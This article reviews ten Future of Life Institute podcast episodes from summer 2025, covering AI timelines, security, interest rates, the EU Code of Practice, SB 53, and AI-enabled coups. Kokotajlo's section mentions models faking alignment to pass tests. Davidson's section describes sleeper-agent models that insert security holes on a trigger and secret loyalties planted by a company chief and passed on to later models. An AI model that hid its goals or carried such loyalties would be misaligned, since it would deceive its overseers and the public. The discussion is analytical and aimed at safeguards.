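# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, July to September 2025

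## The podcast, its ten episodes and the events of summer 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic and existential risks from powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It makes grants, runs educational programmes and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. It also produces a podcast of interviews, usually with one guest and lasting an hour or two. According to FLI's profile page *Gus Docker*, Docker hosts and directs the podcast and studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen. The page presents the show as part of the same mission as the grants and lobbying. The show notes for summer 2025 name no outside sponsor.

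FLI has policy aims. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with FLI's Anthony Aguirre, lists among FLI's projects an effort to improve the EU's AI Act and the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. An earlier FLI episode made the case for a slowdown coordinated by governments and for building "tool AI" in place of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do). Even the web page for an interview about bond markets, Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), has carried an appeal to sign a statement against unsafe superintelligence. Because an advocacy group chose the guests, agreement among them is weak evidence of what AI researchers at large believe.

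### Ten episodes and three events

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released ten podcast episodes between 3 July and 26 September 2025. The first five run from 70 to 114 minutes, according to FLI's listing. Three events related to the episodes' subjects took place during the same period. The EU published its voluntary Code of Practice on how providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares released their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

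| Date (2025) | Episode or event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Episode: Daniel Kokotajlo | The AI race and transparency in AI development |
| 10 July | **Event: EU Code of Practice** | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 11 July | Episode: Anders Sandberg | What could follow superintelligence |
| 17 July | Episode: Tom Davidson | AI-enabled coups |
| 23 July | **Event: US AI Action Plan** | Federal AI policy |
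| 31 July | Episode: Calum Chace | AI and employment |
| 15 August | Episode: Benjamin Todd | Feedback loops in AI progress; preparing for AGI |
| 22 August | Episode: Esben Kran | Security in a world with AGI |
| 1 September | Episode: Basil Halperin | What interest rates imply about AI timelines |
| 10 September | Episode: Luke Drago | The "intelligence curse" |
| 16 September | **Event: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*** | The case against building superintelligence |
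| 18 September | Episode: Nate Soares | The book |
| 26 September | Episode: Beatrice Erkers | Two alternatives to a race for AGI |

Some listings leave out the Future of Life Institute's interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), which is dated 10 September.

Only the book was the declared subject of an episode. Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025) came out two days after the book was published, and its notes introduce Soares as the book's co-author. The show notes for the ten episodes don't name the Code or the Action Plan. The episodes closest to those documents in subject, with Kokotajlo and Davidson, came out about a week before them, so any comparison between the episodes and the documents comes from outside the show.

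Release dates can also mislead readers about when a conversation took place. The Future of Life Institute released *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* in mid-August, but Todd refers to March as "now" and says forecasters expect GPT-5 in the summer. GPT-5 was already out when the episode was released. A guest may not mention an event in July simply because the conversation took place in spring.

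### Sandberg on heat, shipping and reliability

The guests use "superintelligence" for an AI system better than the best humans at every mental task. In Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Docker asked Anders Sandberg, a futurist who worked for years at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, how far the world might get by 2040 if such a system arrived in 2030. Sandberg added the assumption that alignment goes well enough. Alignment means making an AI system have the goals its developers intend, not just behave as if it had them.

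Much of Sandberg's answer concerns delay. A data centre takes a few years to build, and a ship carrying servers from Taiwan takes just as long to arrive however intelligent the buyer is. A superintelligence might invent a cargo airship to save time, but the aviation regulator would still want to test it. Heat is a harder limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as waste heat, which today is too small to matter. Sandberg estimates that a hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the Earth by about one degree even if it released no carbon dioxide.

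He expects data centres to move into orbit eventually, though cooling them there is difficult. Air and water carry heat away on the ground, but in a vacuum a machine can only radiate it. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a radiator at 80°C sheds about twice as much per square metre as one at 20°C. Because chips work best cold, an orbital data centre would need very large radiators.

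Later in the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker suggested predictability as a goal for AI safety, but Sandberg preferred reliability. A user knows what a predictable system will do, but can trust what a reliable one will do without knowing the details, as a child trusts a good parent. Sandberg worries that a system whose every output the user can foresee will never produce a new idea, and that a society that depends on everything going as forecast is brittle.

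Sandberg bases his hope for reliability on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann. Critics told von Neumann that a bigger computer would always be broken, because its valves failed so often. He replied that an engineer could replace each component with three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy fails independently with probability p, and the vote itself never fails, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. A failure rate of 10% drops to 2.8%, and a second layer of voting brings it to about 0.2%. If p is above 50%, voting increases the failure rate. Sandberg thinks AI may have a similar threshold and may cross it within a few years, though he says nobody knows where it lies.

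Three copies of one model will often make the same mistake instead of erring independently, and then the vote adds nothing. Docker raised a different problem. Unreliability keeps AI agents from carrying out long plans, so anyone who fears such agents might not want to fix it. Sandberg agreed that there is a case for not letting reliability rise too quickly, but said that safety also depends on it, because making a system safe only some of the time achieves nothing.

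### Kran on security

A majority vote guards against accidents but does less against an attacker, who can search for the one input that fools every copy. Esben Kran, co-director of Apart Research, discusses deliberate attacks in the Future of Life Institute's *AGI Security*. He describes ordinary cybersecurity as a layer that a company adds to a finished product, or a team it pays to stand guard. Kran wants engineers to build security into the foundations of everything they make, because he expects both the weapons and the targets to change.

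He calls past malware "dumb" because it copied itself from machine to machine by simple fixed rules, yet he estimates that NotPetya and similar programs caused over $100 billion in damage. He coined "sentware" for malware that improves itself, tries new approaches when one fails and manipulates the people who use the system. His argument doesn't depend on whether it is really sentient. The targets also expand to include human minds. A person infatuated with an AI companion is open to influence, as is anyone whose news passes through a model that a single company controls, and firewalls can't protect them.

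Kran does not think private companies will fix this without outside pressure. He cites the $500 billion planned for the Stargate data-centre project as evidence that they have the money. But they earn it from stronger models and more computing power, and security brings in no revenue of its own. He wants every data centre that runs frontier AI to meet SL5, a far stricter security level than data centres have needed before.

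Surveillance is the harder subject in the Future of Life Institute conversation. If AI lets one person build a biological weapon, a government that takes the risk seriously will want to watch everybody. Kran proposes instead to spread the checking across many computers, as web encryption does. The US government once wanted to restrict encryption, but banks needed it to protect payments, and today it secures ordinary browsing without central oversight. He imagines similar protocols for AI agents, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact about a system without revealing the data behind it.

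Docker doubted that the internet, which volunteers partly maintain, was a good model, and Kran answered that its distributed design is sturdier than people think. A bigger problem with the analogy is that encryption protects two parties who both want protection, but doesn't stop somebody from running a dangerous model at home. Kran partly concedes this when he says that once very capable open models are in circulation "you do need a surveillance state". His plan therefore requires acting while the supply of advanced chips still depends on a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

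### Todd on three feedback loops

How long that window stays open depends on the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent much of his Future of Life Institute interview on what could suddenly speed up that progress. People in the field use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid progress that follows once AI systems do AI research themselves. Todd distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive it.

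**Algorithms.** Todd cites estimates that, if AI systems can replace human AI researchers, the chips available around 2027 to 2030 could run the equivalent of 1 million to 100 million of them, at least a hundredfold increase in the research workforce. The number of chips would stay the same, however, and researchers need chips for experiments. Each round of improvement would lead to a bigger one only if doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the algorithms; otherwise the feedback loop would fade. Todd thinks the historical record is close to that threshold and puts the odds at roughly fifty-fifty. He quotes work by Tom Davidson that puts the likely result at three to ten years of progress in a single year. Efficiency has been rising about threefold a year, so three years of progress would be a 27-fold gain, enough to run 270 million automated researchers on hardware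 that previously ran 10 million.

AI can help design better chips and make more of them. Historical evidence supports this feedback loop more strongly, because doubling the inputs to the semiconductor industry has produced much more than double the computing power. But the loop would run more slowly, since factories must make and ship each generation of chips.

**Robots.** Twice as many workers and factories produce about twice the output, or slightly more because of economies of scale. If robots can staff the factories that build robots, the whole economy can expand itself this way. Todd estimates that the world's car plants could be converted to produce about a billion robots a year. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to just under $11,000. He thinks the running cost could fall to about 20 cents an hour.

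An economy that doubled every year would grow a hundredfold in about seven years. Todd notes that humanity uses about one ten-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, which leaves room for that growth. But Sandberg expects the waste heat from a hundredfold increase to warm the planet by a degree. Solar power would add less heat than fusion or fossil fuels, since much of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the ground anyway.

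Todd cautions that none of this is certain, and in the same interview he explains why progress might stall. Progress so far has come from rapid growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and he expects both to become hard to sustain between 2028 and 2032. A training run for a GPT-6-class model might cost $10 billion to $30 billion. The next step up would cost more than $100 billion, about a year of Google's profits. AI chips have been taking factory capacity from phone chips, but once there is none left to take, further growth will require new plants. Data centres might use 4% of US electricity in 2028, so another tenfold increase would need 40%.

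Todd concludes that an intelligence explosion either starts within about seven years or takes much longer. A wholly new technique could change this, but the odds of finding one also depend on how many people are looking. His argument makes a stronger case for the slowdown than for its date. Several separate bottlenecks fall around 2030, which Todd himself finds a bit odd, and investors willing to pay for one more round would move them all.

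### Halperin on interest rates

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, shares Todd's view that the outcome depends on the strength of the loop. A strong loop produces explosive growth, a moderate one produces the steady exponential growth of the past two centuries, and a weak one levels off. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he approached the question by asking what people with money at stake expect.

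The argument goes back to a January 2023 post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, which later became an academic paper. People save in order to have more later. If they expect to be very rich soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect to be dead, they have none. Either way savings become scarce, and borrowers must pay more for them. The relation is:

r = ρ + δ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. σ measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. The lower σ is, the more growth raises r.

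With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, no extinction risk and σ equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. If growth is instead 30%, Halperin's benchmark for transformative AI, incomes double in under three years and the rate is 31%. With 2% growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 13%. A long bond's rate averages the yearly rates over its life, so if traders were certain of twenty normal years followed by ten years of 30% growth, the thirty-year rate would be about 12%. Real rates on thirty- to fifty-year bonds were low when the post appeared. Chow and colleagues estimated that if the market was wrong, traders were passing up gains of at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

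Halperin prefers interest rates to share prices because good and bad outcomes push rates in the same direction. Aligned AI might sharply raise a chipmaker's share price, while unaligned AI would make the shares worthless.

However, this test can't easily detect a small probability of the explosive scenario. If investors give that scenario a 10% chance, a thirty-year bond loses about a tenth of its value, because a dollar would be worth almost nothing to its owner in so rich a world. Spread over thirty years, that loss raises the interest rate from 3% to only about 3.3%. A 50% chance would raise it to about 5.1%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but investors could still give it some chance while rates stay low.

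Halperin told the Future of Life Institute podcast that thirty-year real rates had risen by about a percentage point since the post in January 2023. On the numbers above, that rise would fit investors going from ignoring the scenario to giving it roughly a one-in-four chance, but it would also fit many other explanations. Halperin attributes the larger rise since 2020 mostly to central banks fighting inflation, and says there is no definitive way to separate out the effect of AI.

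Docker objected that future money may be worth more than the formula assumes, because it will buy things that do not exist yet. Halperin calls this one of the two or three best objections and credits it to the economist Philip Trammell, whose example is a member of Genghis Khan's horde who could only spend an extra dollar on another horse. Someone who expects life-extending medicine in five years has a strong reason to save, and that saving pushes interest rates down. Halperin replies that across some 60 countries and several decades, higher growth has gone with higher real rates, even though new goods kept appearing. He adds that in an economy growing at 30% a year, people could probably afford the medicine without saving for it.

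The first reply depends on how closely AI-driven growth resembles past growth. Halperin grants that AI might favour new goods over more of the existing ones, and says that hardly anyone has measured how much each contributed to past growth. The second reply depends on the gains reaching ordinary people. He allows that they may not, and that workers who fear for their jobs would save more.

His main caveat is that the method covers only two outcomes, rapid growth in what people consume and human extinction. If a secret project built AGI without leaks, or if robots built a separate economy in the desert that made few humans richer, rates might not move beforehand. Markets also price distant events less accurately than near ones, because a trader who bets against a thirty-year mispricing may have to wait thirty years for the money.

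Because of that last weakness, the method is most useful for arguing against very short timelines. Docker asked how Halperin would settle an argument with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected AGI by 2027 or 2028. Halperin answered that market prices make him substantially more confident that such an early date is wrong. He added that he is more bullish on transformative AI than market prices imply, and has moved at least half his working time from monetary policy to the economics of AI.

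## Daniel Kokotajlo on company secrecy, and the EU Code of Practice

Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*, he explained the forecast behind his early date for AGI, which Halperin doubts on market evidence. His main recommendation to companies and governments was that AI developers should publish far more about their work. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which came out a week later, companies write down much of what he asked for, but mostly for a regulator to read.

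### The AI 2027 forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described the next few years in detail, as their best guess and not as a recommendation. In their scenario, an AI company builds a system in March 2027 that can do the work of its best programmers, faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo told Docker that getting from there to a system that can do all of AI research as well as the best people might take six months. An AI researcher far better than any human would follow a couple of months later, and superintelligence a month or two after that. He rounded the total to about a year, but said it could go five times faster or several times slower.

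Each stage speeds up the next. Superhuman coders make AI research go 5 times faster, an AI equal to the best human researchers makes it go 25 times faster, and superintelligence up to 2,000 times faster. These figures compare a company that uses its AI systems for research with the same company working without them, rather than comparing the future with today's pace. In *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take five. Neither version of the company gets much more computing power, so the multiplier measures progress in algorithms alone.

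Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would speed up coding about 100 times. The multiplier for these coders is much smaller because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. If writing code took up half of a project, doing it instantly would only halve the project's length.

To get dates, the forecasters guess how long each step would take human researchers, then divide by how much they expect AI to speed up the work. They allow 19 years of unaided human work for the step from an AI that matches the best researchers to one that far surpasses them. With a 25-fold speedup, that would take about nine months. Their median for this step is about four months, because they expect the speedup to climb from 25 towards 250 during the step. But the 19 years is very uncertain. Their 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years, or from five weeks to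 fifteen years at a constant 25-fold speedup.

Kokotajlo told the Future of Life Institute podcast that he based the model on human research times because people have at least some experience of how long science takes. He said he wouldn't put too much weight on the guesses, and pointed out that every claim added to a scenario lowers the odds that all of it comes true. By the end of the interview, he favored 2028 or even 2029 over 2027 as the date when "all this stuff" would start.

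Docker asked whether a shortage of chips would hold everything up. Kokotajlo replied that the estimates already assume no new chips, and that better algorithms could achieve a great deal on existing ones. He cited John von Neumann, whose brain was small and learned from little data, as evidence that a modest rack of chips could in principle run a mind of that quality. This is a good argument that algorithms have room to improve, but it gives little indication of how fast they could. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* sets out four improvements that together might produce a 2,500-fold speed-up, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half of them, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

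### Kokotajlo's case for publishing

If the last stretch to superintelligence took only two months, a company would have little reason to sell products, because its chips would be more valuable to it for research. The US president might not learn that AI had taken over the research until superintelligence already existed. If the last stretch took five years, the company would still need customers and investors, and outsiders could follow its progress.

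Kokotajlo thinks outsiders need to see more than test scores, because a model that is only pretending to be aligned can do as well in tests as one that is. He compares this with cars, where the first test will expose an engine that catches fire but may miss a brittle metal part that breaks only after 10,000 miles. A carmaker can then recall the car, but he sees no way to recover once misaligned systems are running the research. Developers could choose designs that are easier to check, such as models whose written reasoning faithfully shows how they reach an answer. In *AI 2027* that choice delays a developer by a few months, and Kokotajlo expects company leaders who are trying to beat each other to refuse to accept the delay nearly every time.

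He wants companies to publish documents that he says they already have:

- what their models can do, with test results;
- the goals and values they train the models to have;
- a safety case, meaning a written argument, with its assumptions stated, that a system is safe enough for a given use;
- how they will check whether their alignment technique is working;
- which work inside the company they have handed over to AI.

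Outside experts could then spot a false assumption before it mattered. Kokotajlo estimates that about 700 people have spent at least a year on how to understand and control AGI-level systems, and that perhaps 70 of them are really good at it. A single company might have ten people on the problem, who share an employer and a temptation to be optimistic. The 700 is a guess, but the argument would work as well with 300 or 3,000, as long as most of them work outside that company.

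He also expects that if Congress knew what was happening inside the companies, it would demand more answers and might start on regulations and treaties that ease the race. Publishing a model's intended goals would make it harder for a chief executive to build in a hidden loyalty, a danger that Tom Davidson discussed on the show two weeks later. For the same reason, Kokotajlo wants companies to publish who may give the models orders and to keep logs of what people ask them to do.

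Companies usually answer that openness helps competitors and China. Kokotajlo mentions this in the interview but doesn't really address it. Test results and a list of intended goals probably reveal little, but a full description of a training technique could be useful to a rival. He doesn't say what companies should be allowed to keep secret.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Kokotajlo doesn't mention European law in the interview. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for providers took effect on 2 August 2025. The Transparency chapter covers technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on a model. Under the Copyright chapter, a provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting website owners' instructions to keep crawlers out.

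The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

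A signatory writes two main documents. The Framework sets out how the company will assess these risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as models approach that level. The Model Report applies the Framework to one model and explains why the company thinks it is safe enough to release. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, without redactions. Most of Kokotajlo's list has a counterpart in them:

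| Kokotajlo wants companies to publish | What the AI Office receives under the Code |
|---|---|
| Test results | Results of the model's risk evaluations |
| Intended goals and values | A specification of how the provider intends the model to behave |
| Safety case | Reasons why the risks are acceptable, and conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold |
| Checks on whether alignment works | Descriptions of the safety measures and their limits |
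| Who may give the models orders | Who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk |

The public may see much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. So the Code gives a regulator the information Kokotajlo wants released, but most of his 700 experts would never see it. Signatories often have to bring in independent evaluators, which partly makes up for this.

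A bigger gap is that the Model Report isn't due until a company puts a model on the EU market. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research might not have to file a report on it, and this is the situation that worries Kokotajlo most.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and the duties come from the Act, so a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. This addresses the complaint about compulsion better than the one about scope. The Act requires providers, in general terms, to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, while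 the Code adds specifics, such as when to use outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign has to guess how much of that detail the AI Office will expect anyway.

The Commission could not fine these providers for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed it to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

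### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Before the Code existed, several developers had written frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. FLI graded seven companies in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, published on 17 July. Its staff gathered public documents and companies' survey answers on 33 indicators, and a panel of outside experts used this evidence to assign grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C−). xAI and Meta each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F. No company scored above a D on planning for existential safety.

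FLI campaigns for stricter rules, so low grades help its case, although the outside panel provides some protection against bias. The index also relies largely on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer could get a poor grade. Kokotajlo would presumably say that outsiders cannot tell such a developer from a careless one.

Google DeepMind revised its framework on 22 September. It added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it watches for, and extended its safety case reviews, which had covered external launches, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This partly closes the gap in the Code, but the company reviews its own safety cases.

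California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, comes closer to what Kokotajlo asked for because it requires publication. Since 1 January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations have had to publish their frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, though they may redact trade secrets from what they publish. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

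By 2026 some of the outside criticism that Kokotajlo had hoped for had appeared. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey on how people used the model was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

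The redactions in Anthropic's next report, in August, hid how close the company thought AI was to doubling the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

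### How fast AI research was going by late 2026

The best public evidence on Kokotajlo's multiplier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

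Before this, Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved later and then earlier again. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

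METR's estimate changed that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

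That is a large change to base mainly on one report. METR's low figure of 1.3 would leave AI's contribution at only about 1.2, which would be much less surprising. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a serious reason and the one Kokotajlo expected companies to give.

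Getting from a speed-up of 1.7 to one of 25 depends on whether the feedback loop that Todd described keeps strengthening on a fixed supply of chips. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave such a loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

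As his dates moved closer, Kokotajlo asked for more transparency than he had on the FLI podcast. His team's *AI 2040* plan, which he explained to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July, calls for "total research transparency", with companies publishing essentially everything about how they train their models. They would do this as part of a verified agreement between the US and China to slow down, which would weaken the objection that openness helps a rival win the race. In August he told Lawfare that a transparency law on its own "matters" but leaves the companies racing.

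## Tom Davidson on AI-enabled coups, and the US AI Action Plan

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their models' intended goals partly so that no chief executive can build in a hidden loyalty. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, discussed that danger at length in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), released on 17 July. He uses "AI-enabled coup" to mean a few people using AI to seize power illegitimately, rather than AI seizing power for itself. Six days later the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan contains nothing about coups, but much of it concerns how the armed forces and civilian agencies should buy and use AI.

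### Why replacing people matters

Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, rebroadcast the interview as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In it, Davidson says that a minority of the army usually carries out a coup and presents it to everyone else as already done. The plotters still need a fair number of soldiers to take part and senior officers to stand aside. Even a successful dictator has to share some power with supporters who might otherwise revolt.

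Davidson argues that this check survives as long as AI only assists people. A president with brilliant AI advisers still needs soldiers to carry out a coup, and the soldiers can refuse. Once robots can fight on their own, the president no longer needs the soldiers' consent. Strikes also lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

He applies the same reasoning to civil servants. When DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, tried to fire federal staff, it met resistance, and the government still needed people to function. AI replacements that obeyed the president would remove both obstacles. Davidson considers a gradual loss of democracy as well as a sudden coup, and cites Venezuela and Hungary, where elected leaders weakened the checks on their power over many years.

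This is the most persuasive part of his case, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or a particular date. But full replacement is a demanding condition, because an army that is 90% automated still has mechanics and technicians who could refuse to help. Davidson allows that cruder drones might be enough if the sitting president backed the coup and pressed the rest of the military not to intervene.

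### Three routes to a coup

The most straightforward route is for a head of state to demand AI that is openly loyal to him. A US president could argue that a robot army should obey its commander in chief, and could fire the officers who objected. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the US constitution but isn't sure it would be illegal, since nobody has had to write laws for robot soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the army from most domestic law enforcement, but it works largely because officers refuse unlawful orders.

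The main worry about secret loyalties is that the chief executive of an AI company could build them into its models. In one scenario, AI systems already do all the company's research, and the chief executive fears that the government will take over the technology and misuse it. He has the next generation of models built to appear law-abiding while remaining loyal to him. Those models then help design later models and military equipment, and build the same loyalty into them.

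Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", which behave well until something triggers them. Davidson gives the example of a model that writes sound code until it sees that the year is 2026, then adds security holes. Such models don't worry him much, because if a password triggers the bad behaviour, the buyer can reword every instruction to keep the password out. He worries more about a system that behaves like a human spy, doing its job well for years and judging for itself when to act. He finds this more plausible than an AI that develops secret aims by accident, because a team of engineers would be trying to produce it. Those engineers could reveal the plot, so Davidson's scenario starts once AI does the engineering, when the plot would be much easier to hide.

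Exclusive access, unlike both of these routes, does not require other people to put the AI into powerful positions. If one project gets far enough ahead, a few of its leaders could divert 1% of its computing power and ask millions of copies of a superintelligent system how to take power. Davidson imagines the copies doing a month of research every day, on a server that nobody outside is watching.

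Docker pointed out that smaller companies and open models have so far kept fairly close to the leaders. Davidson expects the gap to grow, partly because spending on AI development is tripling every year. At that rate, a $10 billion project would grow to $1 trillion in a little over four years, and the world doesn't yet make $1 trillion of chips a year. A three-month lead could also become a large one if the leader automated its research first. A government that merged all US projects into one would create the same gap deliberately.

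Competition between companies makes secret loyalties and exclusive access harder to exploit, but it does little to prevent open loyalty, because a president who wants an obedient army needs only one supplier.

### From a quarter of world output to more than half

Docker asked whether one country could outgrow all the others. Davidson thinks AI could easily raise the US share of world output from 25% to more than half, and that lasting exclusive control of smarter-than-human AI could raise it above 90%. Workers receive about half of world output as wages. If American companies owned the AI that replaced those workers, much of that money would go to the United States.

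By Davidson's figures, foreign workers earn about 37.5% of world output, so the US share would rise to 62.5% if it captured all their wages. But he acknowledges that China is well ahead in robots, which would do the physical work. Elsewhere in the interview, he estimates that pay for mental work is 30% of world output or more. At 30%, capturing only the foreign part would bring the US share to about 47.5%, just under half.

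The price of AI labour is a bigger problem for the argument. When a machine replaces a worker, its owner doesn't automatically collect the worker's old wage. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, and foreign customers keep most of the saving. Davidson's result therefore requires something close to an American monopoly, which other governments would have strong reasons to tax or break.

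He then argues that the lead would be self-reinforcing. The world economy once took thousands of years to double, took about 300 years around 1400, and has recently taken about 30. If AI revives that acceleration, bigger economies might grow faster than smaller ones. The US economy is about ten times the size of Britain's; if it doubled every 10 years and Britain's every 20, it would be twenty times the size after two decades. But the long-run pattern is for the world as a whole, and countries copy one another's inventions. Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones because of this copying, so to widen its lead, the US would have to keep its new technology to itself.

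Davidson considers it a stretch for a single company to outgrow the rest of the world without governments stepping in. A company that got part of the way would still have more money for lobbying and more control over the factories that make weapons. A dominant country could also sponsor coups abroad, for example by selling another government AI systems with hidden loyalties.

### The 10% estimate

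Davidson guesses that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years is about 10%. If he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends, he would guess that the risk of a coup is around 2%. His first figure is higher because he expects fast AI progress and thinks the US barely regulates AI companies and is doing a poor job of constraining its president.

A 10% risk over 30 years, spread evenly, would be about one chance in 285 each year, but Davidson expects the danger to peak as AI takes over government and military work, then fall. He thinks democracies could end up safer than they are today if the AI systems doing that work are built to protect the balance of power. He gives no figure for the next five years, saying only that he can't rule out automated AI research in three years, superintelligence in four and a coup a year later.

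### Davidson's remedies

Davidson wants rules in place before the technology arrives. He thinks AI in government should follow the law and do only official, nonpartisan work. Different people should command different groups of military robots, so that a president still has to give orders through other humans. If Congress, the courts and the armed forces had all agreed on this in advance, a president who asked for a personal robot army would be refused at once.

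Davidson proposed guarding against hidden loyalties through "system integrity", a development process so secure that nobody, including the chief executive, can tamper with a model unnoticed. Researchers could find out what this takes by running contests in which one team plants a loyalty and another looks for it. Letting the second team see the training data, or limiting the first team to one stage of training, would show which safeguards matter most. He said that no leading company had achieved system integrity, and that he knew of no outside organisation working to certify it.

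He also wants companies to stop giving anyone a model that will do whatever it is told. An employee who needs help with cyberattack research should get only that capability. He thinks the law should require companies to share their strongest systems with outside evaluators and government security teams. Davidson wants Congress and the courts to know how companies and the executive branch use dangerous capabilities, but he doesn't think the public needs every detail, whereas Kokotajlo prefers publication.

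Docker raised the problem that the people best placed to stage a coup can also switch off the safeguards. A chief executive could cut off the evaluators just before the dangerous model was ready. Davidson agreed that this was a big issue, but replied that hardly anyone sets out to stage a coup. People gain power step by step as they remove obstacles to whatever they want to do this month. If the safeguards take few resources and rarely get in the way, a chief executive has little reason to remove them, and colleagues who understand the danger will notice an attempt.

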